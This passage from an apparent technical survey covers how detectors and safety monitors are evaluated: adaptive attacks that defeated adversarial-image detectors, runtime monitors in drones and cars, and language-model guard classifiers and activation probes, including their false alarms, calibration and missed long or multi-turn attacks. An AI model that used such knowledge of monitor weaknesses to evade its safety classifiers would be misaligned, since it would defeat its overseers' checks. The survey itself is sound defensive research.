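The AUROC at λ = 5 is also misleading because, at a budget of 4/255, 94% of the "attacked" images kept their original label. The low value therefore mostly reflects harmless images. An operator would need to know how many images both change the label and evade the detector. The results at λ = 1 are more worrying, since 86% of attacks at the larger budget changed the label while the AUROC fell to 0.67.

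### Ten defeated detectors

The failures of earlier image detectors are a strong reason to insist on adaptive tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them. Some of the detectors used a second neural network to recognise altered images, while others looked for unusual statistics or checked whether the answer stayed the same after blurring or random changes.

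Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra label for altered images to the classifier. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only 10% larger on average.

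Carlini and Wagner also showed that an attacker can succeed without access to the trained detector, by building a similar one and attacking that. They concluded that the supposed signs of an altered image are mostly side effects of the attacks researchers had used. Instability under blurring could be another such side effect.

### Checking the strength of the attack

An adaptive test can also give false reassurance. If an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to tell these cases apart by planting a weakness that a good attack should find.

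For each test image, the testers keep the network's internal features but replace its final layer. They sample random changes to the image, some well below the attack's size limit and others at it, and train the new final layer to give the two groups different labels. This guarantees that at least one allowed change alters the label. They then run the original attack on the modified network. If it can't find such a change, its failure against the real network is little evidence that the network is robust. They also try random search, because the test is too easy to be useful if random search succeeds as often as the attack.

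A system with a separate detector needs two versions of the test, and an adequate attack must pass both. In the regular version, the attack has to find a planted image that does not trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely triggers. In the inverted version, the attack therefore has to find a planted image that does trigger the detector.

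Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences and required each attack to find at least 95% of the planted weaknesses. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one, a programming error caused the attack to find only 4% of the planted weaknesses. After the researchers corrected the error and ran the attack for longer, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

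Another of the 13 was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Its original evaluation attacked only the classifier, and that attack found 26% of the planted weaknesses in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 99% to less than 12%.

The share of failures doesn't show how common weak evaluations are, because other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences. The test also missed two flawed evaluations, one of them because it used a sound attack with the wrong labels, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. For the consistency check, a planted weakness could show whether the low success rate at λ = 5 is due to a strong detector or a weak attack.

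### Robust detection implies robust classification

Florian Tramèr gave a mathematical reason to doubt claims of easy detection in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022). His argument concerns a system that can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
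- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε.

Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on the image. If the system accepts the image, the classifier gives the same label.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and gives that image's label.

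Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε/2. The search always succeeds, because the system accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. If the search finds a different accepted image first, that image is at most ε/2 from the altered image and therefore at most ε from the original, so its label is correct by the second condition.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a robust detector at ε if it rejects every image within ε/2 of one it labels differently.

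The proof assumes that the detector withstands every change within ε, including changes designed to evade it. It also does not account for computing time. Nobody could search all the images within ε/2 of a photograph, so the method does not produce a usable classifier. A practical detector could still be easier to build than a practical robust classifier, and many detectors catch attacks that were not designed to evade them.

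The result is most useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. The detector by Yang and colleagues rejected 5% of clean images and supposedly failed on 1% of images under attack. Leaving aside the classifier's ordinary mistakes, at least 94% of images would then meet both of Tramèr's conditions, which would imply a classifier that resists every attack at half the distance on about 94% of images. Any reason to doubt that such a classifier exists is therefore also a reason to doubt the claim about the detector. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, was the only general-purpose defence that had held up by 2022.

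### Unfamiliar images and attacked images

A detector's success on unfamiliar images is poor evidence of resistance to attack, although developers often use out-of-distribution detectors as a general safeguard. Kalita and Singh gave their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training data. Confidence and the Mahalanobis distance detected them about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.890 and 0.889. Under PGD at 8/255, confidence had an AUROC of 0.023 and the Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.875.

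Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors on attacked images. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. Some of the AUROCs for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, are below.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| ODIN | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

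ODIN is a refined version of the confidence score that first adjusts the image slightly. It had the highest AUROC of all 16 detectors against FGSM but one of the lowest against PGD. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only against FGSM would choose ODIN and get a detector that usually rates PGD images as more normal than clean ones. Fourteen of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 against PGD, and the two exceptions use the Mahalanobis distance.

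The relative version, which adjusts the distance for how unusual an image is overall, performs similarly against all three attacks, but it is not a strong detector. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against PGD was 0.83, about the same as the consistency check's at the smallest budget. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean images, it caught only 51% of attacked ones, compared with 0.7% for confidence. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 detectors performs adequately.

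### Judging images in batches

Other detectors look for an attack in a group of images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent images with a reference set of clean ones. It combines feature spread, which is how widely the features vary from image to image, with noise response, which is how each image's features vary when random noise is added.

A permutation test sets the alarm threshold. It mixes the recent and reference images, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference between the groups. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the difference that only 5% of the splits exceed. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% per batch if the recent images are clean and come from the same source as the reference set.

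The next table shows how often each version of the detector raised an alarm for CIFAR-10 batches made up entirely of images attacked at a budget of 4/255.

| Measurement | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise response | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

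Feature spread looks perfect against an attacker who ignores it but does worst against one who adapts to it. The combined detector is no better than feature spread in the ordinary test, so the benefit of adding the second measurement appears only in the adaptive test. The adaptive attack in each row targeted that row's measurement.

Larger batches help because small differences become easier to distinguish from chance. Tramèr's argument does not rule this out, since it concerns systems that accept or reject each image separately. But a batch detector doesn't identify which images are altered, so an operator has to investigate the whole batch or send it to another detector.

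An attacker can also dilute the attack by mixing attacked images with clean ones. In batches of 50 images under ordinary PGD, the combined detector raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 images were attacked, but only 35% of the time when 10 were. Using feature spread alone raised these rates to 99.8% and 77.8%. An attacker who needs only one image to succeed could hide it among many clean ones. These tests did not include an attacker who both adapted to the detector and diluted the attack.

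At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, a service that checks 10,000 clean images a day in separate batches of 10 could raise up to 50 false alarms a day. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes, as well as attacks, can trigger the detector, because it tests only whether the images differ from the reference set.

### When detectors miss different images

Several detectors together can catch more attacks than any one of them if they miss different images. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacked images, and the system raises an alarm if either detector does. If they miss the same images, the system still misses 20%. If their misses are independent, it misses 4%, and if they never miss the same image, it misses none. The individual detection rates are the same in all three cases, so testers need to count the images that both detectors miss. They also need to measure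 the combined false alarm rate, which can be as high as the sum of the two individual rates.

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, found that different detectors miss only some of the same attacked images. They compared three detectors that look for unusual features in different ways: the Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how closely an image's nearest neighbours surround it. Each pair caught many of the same attacked images, but a substantial number triggered only one of the two.

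Craighero and colleagues then combined the three scores, using weights learned from attacked and clean images. The combination had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in 22 of 24 tests, which covered two networks, three sets of images and four attacks. In each test, the attacked images used to learn the weights came from the same attack as the test images.

The advantage was much smaller against unfamiliar attacks. When Craighero and colleagues set the weights using only FGSM and tested on the other three attacks, the combination had the highest AUROC in 7 of 18 tests. In one test on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.60 against BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, while the Mahalanobis distance alone scored 0.98. LID probably caused the low score. Its AUROC was 0.99 against FGSM but only 0.31 against BIM, and a detector that responds in the wrong direction can cancel out another's correct response.

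Raising an alarm whenever any detector does would avoid this cancellation but produce more false alarms. An adaptive attacker would still look for images that all the detectors miss, and the overlap measured on ordinary attacks does not show how hard such images are to find. Craighero and colleagues expected the differences between their detectors to make finding them difficult, but did not test this.

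## Safety monitors in drones and vehicles

AUROC describes only a detector's scores, but in a drone or a car, an alarm also triggers a physical action that can prevent or cause an accident. These machines rely on perception models, usually neural networks that turn camera images into information such as where pedestrians are. A runtime monitor is a detector that checks a perception model during operation and triggers a safety measure, such as braking or aborting a landing, when the model's output looks unreliable. Most of the errors it has to catch come from bad weather, faulty cameras and the model's own limits, but adversarial images can also cause them.

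### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system. For each input x, S(x) is the safety of everything that follows and M(x) is the progress of the mission, such as how long a car keeps moving. They compare these values for the system without the monitor (subscript 0), the system with it (subscript 1), and a system whose perception model is perfect (subscript *).

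- Safety gain is the average of S₁(x) − S₀(x), the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the average of S*(x) − S₁(x), the hazard that remains.
- Availability cost is the average of M₀(x) − M₁(x), the progress that the monitor prevents.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The safety gain is negative if the monitor increases the hazard.

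Testers have to decide how to calculate S and M. The simplest method is to count each wrong output as one unit of hazard unless the monitor rejects it. The safety gain divided by the model's error rate then equals the detection rate, so the new measures add nothing to the usual counts. A more informative method is to run the whole system and record the accidents.

Guérin and colleagues tried both on a simulated car. In each of the 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The runs included faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

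| What the testers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the perception model | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four of eight, and reduced the car's availability by 80%.

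The 80% figure is so high because the simulated car never restarts after an emergency stop. If false alarms on 6.5% of frames were spread at random, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames and end the drive. A real car could continue, so the figure probably overstates the effect of false alarms. But the simulated car also stops instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be on a road.

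### Choosing where a drone lands

In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared several monitors on the task of finding a safe place for a drone in trouble to land by parachute. A neural network labels each part of the camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and a program ranks possible landing zones. The monitor checks the zones in order, and the drone goes to the first one that passes. If none passes, the drone switches off its motors and opens the parachute where it is.

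The basic monitor re-examines each zone at full image resolution. A more cautious version also rejects a zone if the network's prediction is ambiguous between a safe label and a dangerous one, such as tree and road. A zone containing any road, car or building has a hazard score of 1, and other zones score at most 0.5. The safety gain is the average reduction in the chosen zone's hazard score. Each cell below gives the basic monitor's result followed by the cautious one's.

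| Image fault | Unsafe zones caught | F1 | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% / 89.6% | 0.814 / 0.803 | 0.144 / 0.122 |
| Brightness | 86.3% / 93.0% | 0.863 / 0.870 | 0.144 / 0.164 |
| Fog | 65.7% / 78.3% | 0.714 / 0.760 | 0.099 / 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% / 96.6% | 0.712 / 0.712 | 0.026 / 0.016 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% / 80.8% | 0.729 / 0.738 | 0.134 / 0.053 |
| Pixel trap | 85.8% / 90.3% | 0.797 / 0.765 | 0.087 / 0.055 |

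The cautious monitor always has the higher detection rate, but the basic one has the higher safety gain in five of the six conditions. The cautious monitor also has the higher F1 under fog and shifted pixels, even though its safety gain is lower there. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to safety gain here because it is always lower for the basic monitor.

False alarms matter because rejecting a safe zone sends the drone to the next zone on the list, which may be worse, or leaves it to come down wherever it is. In the study that introduced the three measures, the basic monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the hazard.

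Each condition had only 70 images, so some of the differences are tiny. The gap under fog is about one drone landing in an unsafe zone instead of a safe one. The gap under shifted pixels is six to eleven such landings, which is harder to dismiss.

### Unfamiliar scenes and misread scenes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that out-of-distribution inputs are the wrong target for a monitor. Many developers build monitors to flag these inputs because they assume a model is reliable on familiar data and unreliable elsewhere. But a model can be right about an unfamiliar scene, in which case the monitor rejects a good output. It can also be wrong about a familiar scene, in which case the monitor accepts the error.

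The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. We can check whether the classifier labelled each photograph correctly without deciding whether the photograph is out-of-distribution, which depends on how that term is defined.

Suppose a drone takes 1,000 images. Fifty show snow, which was absent from the training data, but the perception model reads them all correctly. It misreads 50 other images, of ordinary streets, and these errors would cause the drone to land on a road. Monitor U rejects the 50 snowy images, and monitor E rejects the 50 misread ones.

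| | Monitor U | Monitor E |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar images rejected | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Misread images rejected | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.05 |
| Residual hazard | 0.05 | 0 |
| Availability cost | 0.05 | 0 |
| Safety gain if a tenth of fallback landings are unsafe | −0.005 | 0.045 |

Monitor U detects unfamiliar images perfectly but has no safety benefit. The last row covers the case where the fallback action, a parachute landing, is not always safe. If one in ten of these landings ends on a road, monitor U causes five dangerous landings and prevents none.

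Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests on image classifiers. In some tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to categories the classifier did not know, so all its answers on them were wrong. The detector still usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in these tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones. The share missed depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains, but the detector never catches errors on familiar images.

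Four years later, members of the same group tested both kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). They used 2,212 synthetic images, of which the network misread 20.2%. The input monitor compared four properties of each image, such as brightness, with their usual range in the training data. The model monitor compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections.

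| Images | Safety gain, input monitor | Safety gain, model monitor | Availability cost, input monitor | Availability cost, model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.066 |
| Heavy fog | 0.281 | 0.080 | 0.666 | 0.090 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.047 | 0.184 | 0.085 |

On ordinary images, the two monitors had almost the same safety gain, but the input monitor rejected more than twice as many good outputs. Its gain was barely above the roughly 0.039 expected from rejecting the same number of images at random. For the model monitor, random rejection would have given a gain of 0.021, about half its actual gain.

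The result reversed on damaged images. Under heavy noise, the network misread 81.6% of the images, and the input monitor rejected every image. Only 36% of the images that the model monitor rejected were misread, a lower share than random rejection would give. The model monitor checks the boxes that the network draws around possible runways, so it probably had nothing to check when the network found no runway.

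These results support scoring monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, but they aren't evidence against building monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues suggest using both kinds in sequence. This combination, with a further monitor that checked the aircraft's position and angle, removed about half of the hazard on ordinary images. Its availability cost was 0.311, which they consider too high for a safety-critical system. They counted misread images and did not simulate landings, so the effect on safety could be smaller, as it was for the drone.

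### Recent tests in driving

Monitors for self-driving systems also raise many false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors on 100 plans, nine of them unsafe, from driving models that explain their plans in words. SelfOracle, an older monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images, flagged three of the unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Other monitors used a judge to check whether the explanation matched the planned path. One set of these flagged five or six unsafe plans, with 28 to 44 false alarms. Versions with information about the lanes caught more unsafe plans and raised fewer false alarms. None of the monitors that check for a match can properly detect an unsafe plan that matches its explanation.

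Those figures come from plans that nobody carried out, whereas in a closed-loop test the monitor's alarm changes what the simulated vehicle does next. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a navigation monitor this way by rerunning 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm. Braking prevented 82 of them. The alarms therefore came early enough to be useful, but the study has not yet tested whether braking at other times would work as well. It also excluded safe runs from this figure, so the result does not account for unnecessary braking.

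*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report on a simulated driving competition, describes a rule that brakes when the camera shows an obstacle close ahead. An early setting of the rule would have braked at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it would also have braked in 29 of 46 runs without an accident. These figures come from replayed recordings, in which the car does not react to the braking.

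The competition's scoring favours frequent braking. A car loses its score for hitting something in front or to the side but not for being hit from behind, and it gets full marks for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance. A team can therefore improve its score with a setting that would be dangerous on a real road, as the report acknowledges.

### When stopping is the hazard

Unnecessary braking is most dangerous when other vehicles are close behind. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests cars whose laser sensors falsely report obstacles. On highways, these phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and the gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs. A test that counted only collisions with the reported obstacle would show no harm, because the obstacle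 doesn't exist.

In 72.6% of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting slightly longer before braking might therefore avoid many false alarms, but it would delay detection of real obstacles by the same amount.

Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026) describes a car that braked to a stop for no apparent reason near a European motorway tunnel. The automatic emergency brake in the car behind it prevented a crash.

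A stopped vehicle can still be a hazard. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, while the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. In cities, *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found public records of stopped self-driving cars that blocked traffic and interfered with emergency services. Such a stop is usually called a "minimal risk condition", which can be misleading if the vehicle has not compared the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing.

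Some false alarms are less serious. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Tesla cars. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), the regulator had about 300 complaints when it opened the investigation in 2022. After software updates, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The regulator found no significant risk of rear-end collisions.

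*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) adds that the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour without stopping, and that their automatic emergency brakes were not involved. Complaint counts are imperfect because many drivers never report an incident. Still, the case suggests that a measure of lost availability should reflect how hard a vehicle brakes as well as how often.

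### Which scenarios and which fallback

Any system-level score depends on the scenarios and fallback action the testers choose. In the pedestrian test, a monitor that stopped the car immediately would have prevented every accident. On an empty road, no monitor could have any safety gain. The drone's cautious monitor might have scored better if the fallback had been a reliably safe landing instead of a parachute deployed at the current position.

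Guérin and colleagues accept this dependence and state that their measures apply only to a particular model in a particular setting. They see an advantage in making testers write down their assumptions. This is reasonable for a developer with one product, but it makes results from different studies hard to compare.

Evaluators can make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary in several ways. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulates each traffic situation twice, once without braking and once with braking as soon as a reaction is possible. If the car still crashes in the second simulation, the study does not count the collision as avoidable, so unavoidable collisions do not lower the monitor's score.

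*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs 155 simulated routes, each with three versions of the traffic. It counts missed braking and unnecessary hard braking separately, so readers can weigh the two errors for their own setting. The study describes its results as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety. *Dual Stress* repeats its tests under eleven changed conditions, such as delayed or missing sensor readings, without adjusting the alarm thresholds.

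Testers can also search for difficult scenarios. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) looks for near misses in simulation and then tries small variations of them, which exposed 129% more failures than a random search. This method helps find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur, because it deliberately picks unusual situations.

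Estimating how often a monitor raises false alarms requires ordinary driving. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes an emergency braking system that ran for its first 10 million kilometres in "shadow mode", recording when it would have braked without applying the brakes. Experts reviewed every trigger. This method can measure false alarms on real roads without endangering anyone, but reviewing only the triggers does not reveal the dangers that the system missed. It also cannot show what would have happened behind the car if it had braked. Simulations that include the following traffic can show this, provided that testers try more than one fallback action, such as gentle braking or pulling over to the shoulder.

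## Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that offer chatbots and other systems based on language models run safety classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. Some classifiers check the user's prompt and flag requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack. Others check the model's answer. A third kind detects prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document or email to make the model do something its user did not ask for. An alarm usually blocks the request or the answer, so a false alarm can leave someone with a legitimate question without a reply.

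Many safety classifiers are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". For these guard models, the suspicion score is the probability they give to "unsafe". Developers mostly compare them by F1 on public benchmarks. Adaptive attackers succeed much more often against safety classifiers than results on fixed test sets suggest. Even without such attackers, classifiers with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently in use.

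### Harmless text with suspicious words

A classifier can do well on a benchmark by learning which words are common in attacks. For example, a detector that associates "ignore" with prompt injection may block a harmless email containing "please ignore my last message".

*InjecGuard* (October 2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless texts containing words typical of injections. Its developers looked for words that are much more frequent in known injections than in ordinary prompts, removed the irrelevant ones, and had a language model write harmless texts using the rest, so any alarm on these texts is false. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (September 2026) argues that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking realistic messages. Accuracy is also uninformative here, because fewer than 1% of the attempts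 to attack an email assistant in the study's main data set fully succeeded.

In September 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues) compared guard models on six ordinary benchmarks and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows the six models with the highest average F1 on the ordinary benchmarks.

| Guard model | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
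|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.5 | 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3 | 26.7% |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same F1 score, but WildGuard raises nearly twice as many false alarms on these prompts. On NotInject, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms, while Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian raised more as the number of suspicious words increased. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard and reported these results themselves, so they had a stake in how it scored, but not in how the other five classifiers compared with one another.

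A classifier can easily achieve a low false-alarm rate by flagging very little. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2% of the PHTest prompts, but its average F1 was 35.7. Some of the differences between models may also come from using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. Qwen3Guard 8B was better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, so it might perform better with a higher threshold.

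Guard models can also rate a harmless answer as unsafe because of the question before it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama Guard 3 on answers that consisted of a single space. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the question was safe and 16% when it was unsafe, although a blank answer is harmless in both cases. The model may therefore flag a polite refusal because of the request that prompted it.

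### Confidence and calibration

Operators can use a guard model's confidence to set a threshold or to decide which verdicts a person should check. This works best if the model is well calibrated, so that about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

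where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09. Another classifier might also get 76 of the 100 verdicts right but give every verdict a confidence of 76%. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which verdicts to check. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier's confidence is useful.

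In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 data sets, in the broadest independent study covered here. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. On a common set of test prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, and more of those verdicts were wrong than that confidence implied.

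On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a reason to doubt its verdicts. Overconfidence can explain less than half of this calibration error. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 86.6% of the verdicts to be right, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13.4%. If both published figures are correct, most of the calibration error must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An operator who acted only on confident alarms would then ignore many attacks that WildGuard had correctly flagged.

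A common way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If the logit for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the logit for "safe", the confidence is 98%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 and the confidence to 88%, but the verdict stays the same. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small data set and applied it to the others. On prompts, this lowered WildGuard's average expected calibration error only from 14.4% to 14.0% and left Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%. Some models improved more on answers. Operators with labelled examples from their own traffic could probably do better, but many have no such examples.

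Newer figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are lower but come mostly from developers. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (July 2026) reports 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (November 2025) reports that training for robustness to wording cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the larger Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% on one benchmark. The studies used different data, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

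*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard model that reasons in words before it decides. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left no room to adjust the threshold. Limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs cut the model's detection rate to about a tenth of its original level.

An average over all inputs can also hide the kind of error that matters. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators in September 2026. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall expected calibration error (ECE) of the models, at 36.8%. Its ECE was only 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on harmless ones, because it flagged too many of them with high confidence. Choosing a moderator by lowest overall ECE would have selected OLMo-2-7B, at 12.7%, which missed the most harmful items.

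### Longer prompts and unfamiliar traffic

Developers train most safety classifiers on short texts, but users also submit whole code repositories. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its classifiers on such inputs. The study concerns probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Because the language model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

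Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments), most of which were ordinary program code. All four probes below missed 9% to 10% of short attacks.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
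|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes fail in opposite ways because they combine token scores differently. The attention probe takes a weighted average. In a plain average, 100 suspicious tokens that score +2 would trigger an alarm on their own, but adding 899,900 harmless tokens that score −1 pulls the average close to −1.

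MultiMax uses the highest token scores, so harmless text cannot dilute a suspicious passage. But longer prompts are more likely to produce a high score by chance. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

Kramár and colleagues selected for further work a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, found another design that worked about as well. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but required 22 times the computing resources.

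The two attention probes and the AlphaEvolve probe still missed 29% to 36% of attacks that took several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% when Kramár and colleagues used it as a classifier. No method was best on every kind of input, so any overall ranking depends on how testers weight the errors. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarm rates on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of miss rates, which makes sense for a service where attacks are rare.

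They also trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The median version of the best design had a weighted error 3.9 points lower than the median version of a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens. For these probes, design therefore matters more than the random seed, although results can still vary substantially between individual seeds.

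The inputs to a guard model that checks answers can shift when the company changes the model that writes them. Liu and colleagues found that under jailbreaks, WildGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.2% and an F1 of 91.3% on answers from Qwen, compared with 37.3% and 81.6% on answers from Koala.

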